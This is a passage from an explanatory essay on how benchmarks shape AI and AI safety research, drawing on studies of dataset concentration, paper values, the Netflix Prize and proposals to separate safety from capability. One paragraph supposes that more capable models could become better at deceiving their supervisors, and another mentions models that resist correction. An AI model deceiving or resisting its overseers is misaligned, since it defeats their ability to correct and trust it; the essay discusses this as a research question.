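Researchers also used many datasets created for other tasks. These accounted for about 72% of dataset use in the median computer vision community, compared with 27% in language processing. Across the whole catalogue, twelve institutions had produced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government had entirely funded four of the eight leading face recognition datasets.

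This concentration understandably worries people who care about privacy or fairness, since a military sponsor and a person whose face is in the data may disagree about what counts as progress. But Koch and colleagues say it is beyond the scope of their paper to provide evidence that these institutions shape the field's agenda through their datasets. They also give innocent reasons for the concentration, namely that a test needs many users before anyone can tell whether it is good, and that only a few institutions can afford to collect some kinds of data.

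Research concentrated on one dataset can still address many questions. Fifty teams could use the same collection of online comments to study fifty different things about abuse. The data also end in 2021, before most of the current safety benchmarks existed.

### The values in influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked at what researchers say they are trying to achieve. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, and recorded every quality the text presented as desirable.

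| Value | Papers that express it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Sixty-eight of the papers didn't mention any need in society that their work might serve, and another 17 named one without explaining the connection. Only two mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed the possible harm.

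The finding about efficiency shows that a value everybody endorses can still take on a narrow meaning. An efficient method might save electricity or let a poorer laboratory take part in research. But efficiency meant needing few resources in only 15% of the papers that valued it. In most of the others, it meant training larger models or using more data for the same cost.

Labelling the papers required judgement. Pairs of readers who labelled the same paper agreed 87% of the time, but on a stricter measure their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect). The labels are too rough to separate 85% from 88%, but this hardly affects the gap between performance and justice.

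Researchers wrote these papers for reviewers, so the table is a fair guide to what they expected the field to reward. It doesn't show that benchmarks caused those expectations. A mathematician who proves that an algorithm converges quickly probably wouldn't have discussed autonomy even without leaderboards. The sample also favours general methods, and by 2018 fairness researchers had their own conference where they could publish instead. LaCroix and Luccioni describe a feedback loop in which an emphasis on performance leads later researchers to emphasise it too. Birhane and colleagues' counts are consistent with that loop, but they would look similar if researchers had always cared most about making things work.

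Corporate influence is another possible cause, since companies have their own reasons to want performance. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

### Competition for a number

The Netflix Prize, described in *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), illustrates how a metric can hold people's attention. In 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 customers and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A public leaderboard showed each team's progress, and in the last hours some teams kept refreshing the page.

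A team reached the target in 2009, but Netflix never used its solution. The winning system combined 104 algorithms, and the company's engineers didn't think the extra accuracy was worth the work of running it. Netflix also had less need to predict star ratings, which the leaderboard still scored, because it had started streaming films in 2007 and could see what people watched, paused and abandoned.

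The contest clearly drew thousands of people to this problem who would otherwise have done something else. It is harder to say how much the metric contributed, because competitors could also win a large sum of money and got access to data on a scale that few people outside companies had seen. The contest is a better example of how a score can stay in use after its purpose is gone. A leaderboard for refusing dangerous requests could have the same problem if the danger moved from single questions to long conversations, or to agents that act without being asked.

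### Path dependence

Researchers may find it hard to stop using a test even when they know its faults. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and groups their criticisms into nine kinds. One is that benchmarks create path dependence, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Once a successful model has been tested on a dataset, reviewers expect a score on it for the next model. A team with a more suitable test must then use both, or explain why its results aren't comparable with anyone else's.

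The review cites Ott and colleagues, who studied 3,765 benchmarks and found that few became widely used. It also cites Koch and Peterson's account of how several older approaches to AI declined after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning systems improve fairly reliably with more data and computing power, which suits a field that rewards steady gains on a fixed test. Koch and Peterson say that under these incentives "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". But the older approaches may also have declined because deep learning worked better, in which case the benchmarks correctly measured its advantage.

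The mismatch is clearer in medicine. Blagec and colleagues, also cited in the review, asked clinicians what they wanted from AI and compared the answers with the available medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks they most urgently wanted help with had no benchmark. Because this comparison starts from what users need, it reveals a gap that counting papers could not. It doesn't show whether the lack of benchmarks held the work back or whether nobody had made them because the work was hard.

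Eriksson and colleagues can't say how often benchmarks do harm or good, because they selected mainly critical papers. They started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, traced both cited and citing papers, and kept publications whose main subject was the limitations of benchmarks. They generally left out papers that introduced a benchmark or used one successfully. Their review is a useful catalogue of objections, but the 110 critical papers in it shouldn't be counted as independent findings.

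### The argument from structural injustice

Branford and Kraft think the harm is structural. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "structural injustice" for disadvantages that arise when many people follow ordinary rules, even if none of them intends harm.

Their best example concerns languages with little digital text. Most prominent tests of language models are in English, so a company that wants a high score has little reason to pay for data in a language such as Hausa. Researchers who build systems for Hausa speakers also get less recognition. They may find it harder to get funding and students, which leaves fewer people to build the next system. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave Hausa speakers with worse tools.

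Branford and Kraft call this injustice "avoidable", the philosopher Maeve McKeown's term for injustice that powerful people could change but don't. McKeown's example is homelessness in rich countries. On this view, large AI companies have more responsibility than a doctoral student who reports the usual scores, because the companies could change what the field rewards.

The explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require blaming anyone. The charge of "oppression" is less convincing when applied to researchers who get little credit for unfashionable work. Branford and Kraft admit that these researchers resemble the professionals whom Young did not count as powerless. They reply that even skilled people lack power if they can't influence the standards used to judge them, but this is true of much of academia.

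Their paper contains no new data, and it doesn't compare the benchmark system with a realistic alternative. Without public benchmarks, companies and famous universities would still have money and prestige, while a little-known laboratory would have no scores to show and might find it even harder to get noticed.

### The case for shared tests

In the early 1960s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Orr and Kang describe how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write the 26 letters and ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method that had recognized 78.4% of characters in its inventors' test recognized 19.6% of those in the shared data.

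The new handwriting may have been harder to read, so the drop doesn't prove that the inventors did anything wrong. But their paper didn't show how badly the method would do on other people's writing. Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, and for the first time laboratories in different places could settle whose method worked better. He also warned that the dataset was incomplete and should be a temporary standard, but its users largely ignored him.

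Shared tests also helped researchers win back sponsors. American military funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s after extravagant promises. When it returned in 1986, it came with the shared tasks of the Common Task Framework, so officials no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its progress. Some researchers hated this, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". But some laboratories later joined the evaluations without receiving funding.

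Newcomers benefit because a rich institution can pay for a dataset once and let everyone use it. The Netflix contestants included students and hobbyists with no connection to the film business. Koch and colleagues, who criticize the concentration they found, list this lower barrier to entry among the main advantages of benchmarking. The advantage has probably shrunk now that competing for the top score can require enormous computing power.

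*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite having little theory behind them. ImageNet supported real improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade, even though researchers competed intensely over the scores. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Goodhart's law.

Some narrowing is also deliberate. If twenty teams each use their own test, nobody can tell which method is best, so a field that wants to compare methods has to agree to ignore some things for a while. The harm depends on what the field ignores and whether it later returns to those things. A test can draw attention to a neglected subject, as Gender Shades did for darker-skinned women and over-refusal tests did for people whose harmless questions went unanswered.

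This defence is strongest where people agree on the right answer. Two laboratories can check whether a handwritten character is a 7, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot's political joke is safe, and a shared test might only hide that disagreement. Outsiders can still use a disputed safety test to discover that one company's model complies with far more harmful requests than another's.

### Separating safety from capability

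Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores closely track a model's general capability. They therefore propose defining AI safety research, within machine learning, as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general gains in capability. Under this definition, a team would have to show an improvement that it couldn't have got just by training a stronger model.

Their reasoning is partly about money. Companies already spend heavily on capability, so a problem that shrinks as models get stronger will probably shrink without help from safety researchers, and safety funding would achieve more elsewhere. The rule would also make it harder for a company to present an ordinary upgrade as an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

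How much the proposal excludes depends on how strictly people apply it. A funder could refuse to support any work on a benchmark that tracks capability. That would rule out ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and leave tests of sycophancy, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. Or it could keep the benchmark and ask whether a method scores better than the model's capability would predict. Suppose that, across many models, the typical truthfulness score is 20 + 0.8 × capability. (The numbers are invented.)

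| Model | Capability | Predicted truthfulness | Actual truthfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Larger version | 70 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Original with a new training method | 50 | 60 | 68 | +8 |

The larger version has the highest score, but only the new training method has made the model more truthful than its capability would predict. A funder who had thrown out the benchmark would have missed this. The looser rule seems better, although it needs results from enough models to make the prediction reliable.

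One objection is that safety and capability are too entangled to separate. Eriksson and colleagues mention a version of this objection, that a more capable model can also do more harm. They contrast it with Ren and colleagues' concern that blurring safety and capability can hide serious bias and safety problems that persist as models improve. Both points seem right. A hospital that wants safe medical advice needs a model that knows medicine, whether or not a researcher would classify that knowledge as safety. But a funder deciding where an extra million dollars would make a difference has good reason to distinguish safety from capability.

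The relationship could also reverse among models stronger than those Ren and colleagues tested, so that a risk that had fallen with capability starts to rise. For instance, a more capable model might make fewer careless false statements but be better at deceiving the people supervising it, since deception takes some skill. If funders had stopped supporting honesty research because early scores were improving without it, they might have few experts left when the trend reversed.

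The most serious problem is that a team can't use a correlation to show that its work is separable from capability unless someone has already built a benchmark for that work. Research on who should answer for an AI system's mistakes, or on the working conditions of data labellers, has no score to correlate. Neither does a new theory of how a model might come to resist correction. Ren and colleagues restrict their definition to machine learning research, which excuses some of these omissions. But if funders used the definition for safety as a whole, it would correct one kind of narrowing and introduce another by excluding work that has no benchmark.

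### Safety work without scores

Much safety work doesn't aim at a benchmark score. Raji and colleagues recommend other ways to examine a system, including audits, error analysis, and ablation tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. Eriksson and colleagues add red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and bounties for reporting faults.

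Some of these methods also produce numbers. The Gender Shades audit, for example, reported error rates. But auditors can start by asking who might get hurt and follow whatever they find. Auditors at the fictional bank might read a hundred complaints and discover that the refusal letters gave the wrong reasons, a problem that the gap in approval rates would not have shown.

A written safety argument, or safety case, goes further. It states why a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and gives the evidence for each step. Engineers have long written such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. Suppose an AI developer argues that its model won't help an amateur make a nerve agent because it refuses 99% of such requests. A reviewer could ask what happens if the amateur tries 200 times in different words. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer is

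1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

The refusal rate is accurate, but it can't support the conclusion alone. The developer might also have to show that users who keep trying are blocked, or that the answers wouldn't help them much. A safety argument can therefore use benchmark scores while making clear what they leave out. But readers can't easily rank two companies by their safety arguments, and good writing may hide a weak argument.

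In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company retired much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

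This is evidence against the idea that developers pursue only what they can score, since "care" is about as hard to measure as dignity. But outsiders can't tell from a published value how many people work on it or what happens when it conflicts with a product deadline. Training also requires some way to tell better answers from worse ones, whether by a person, a rule or another model. OpenAI may therefore have to turn "care" into something like an internal metric that outsiders can't inspect, whereas they can at least criticize the questions in a public benchmark.

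Branford and Kraft also warn about more open forms of evaluation, in which companies invite the public to attack a model or vote between two answers. The companies usually set the terms and use the results to improve their own products, and volunteers get little chance to say that the company is asking the wrong question. Branford and Kraft would prefer evaluations that affected communities run themselves, which would be fairer but would need a source of funding.

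### Whether benchmarks changed the agenda of safety research

There is little direct evidence on safety researchers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that about 46% of the safety benchmarks appeared in 2023, with 15 more in the first two months of 2024. Building benchmarks has clearly become a popular form of safety work. But chatbots reached a mass audience at about the same time, which gave researchers a reason to test them regardless of what their colleagues were doing. The count also leaves out other kinds of safety research, so it can't show whether benchmarks displaced any of it.

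Safety researchers also work on subjects that lack good benchmarks, so benchmarks alone don't determine what they study. The same review cites Guldimann and colleagues, who found that tests of interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers) were incomplete and that there were almost no tests of corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction). Yet interpretability is one of the best-known branches of safety research, and people have written about corrigibility for years. A missing benchmark may still make a subject harder to publish on or to explain to a funder.

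Influences other than benchmarks can also set the research agenda. Eriksson and colleagues cite research by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that longtermism and effective altruism increasingly inform AI safety research and its benchmark competitions. Longtermism gives great weight to the distant future, and effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. A funder with these views might pay for both a benchmark on catastrophic risk and the research that uses it. Both would then become more common without either causing the other. Model developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues blamed politics and embarrassment for the decline in reporting on bias and the environment, although metrics for both already existed.

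None of these studies shows that a benchmark caused safety researchers to change what they work on. The evidence consists of correlations, historical cases from other parts of AI, and expert testimony. Chess and the Netflix Prize make such an effect plausible, and training gives developers an unusually direct way to raise a score. The size of the effect on safety work is unknown, as is how much it displaces other work.

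The Texas study worked because the pressure on schools changed at known times. Researchers could use similar moments in AI, such as the closure of the Perspective API at the end of December 2026. If Perspective's score kept researchers to one narrow definition of toxicity, papers published after the closure should use a wider range of definitions, and papers on hate speech that never relied on the service should change less. The comparison would be imperfect because demand for the service was already falling. Researchers could also follow safety tests that narrowly made it into a popular evaluation suite and similar ones that narrowly missed, and count how many people work on each test's subject two years later.
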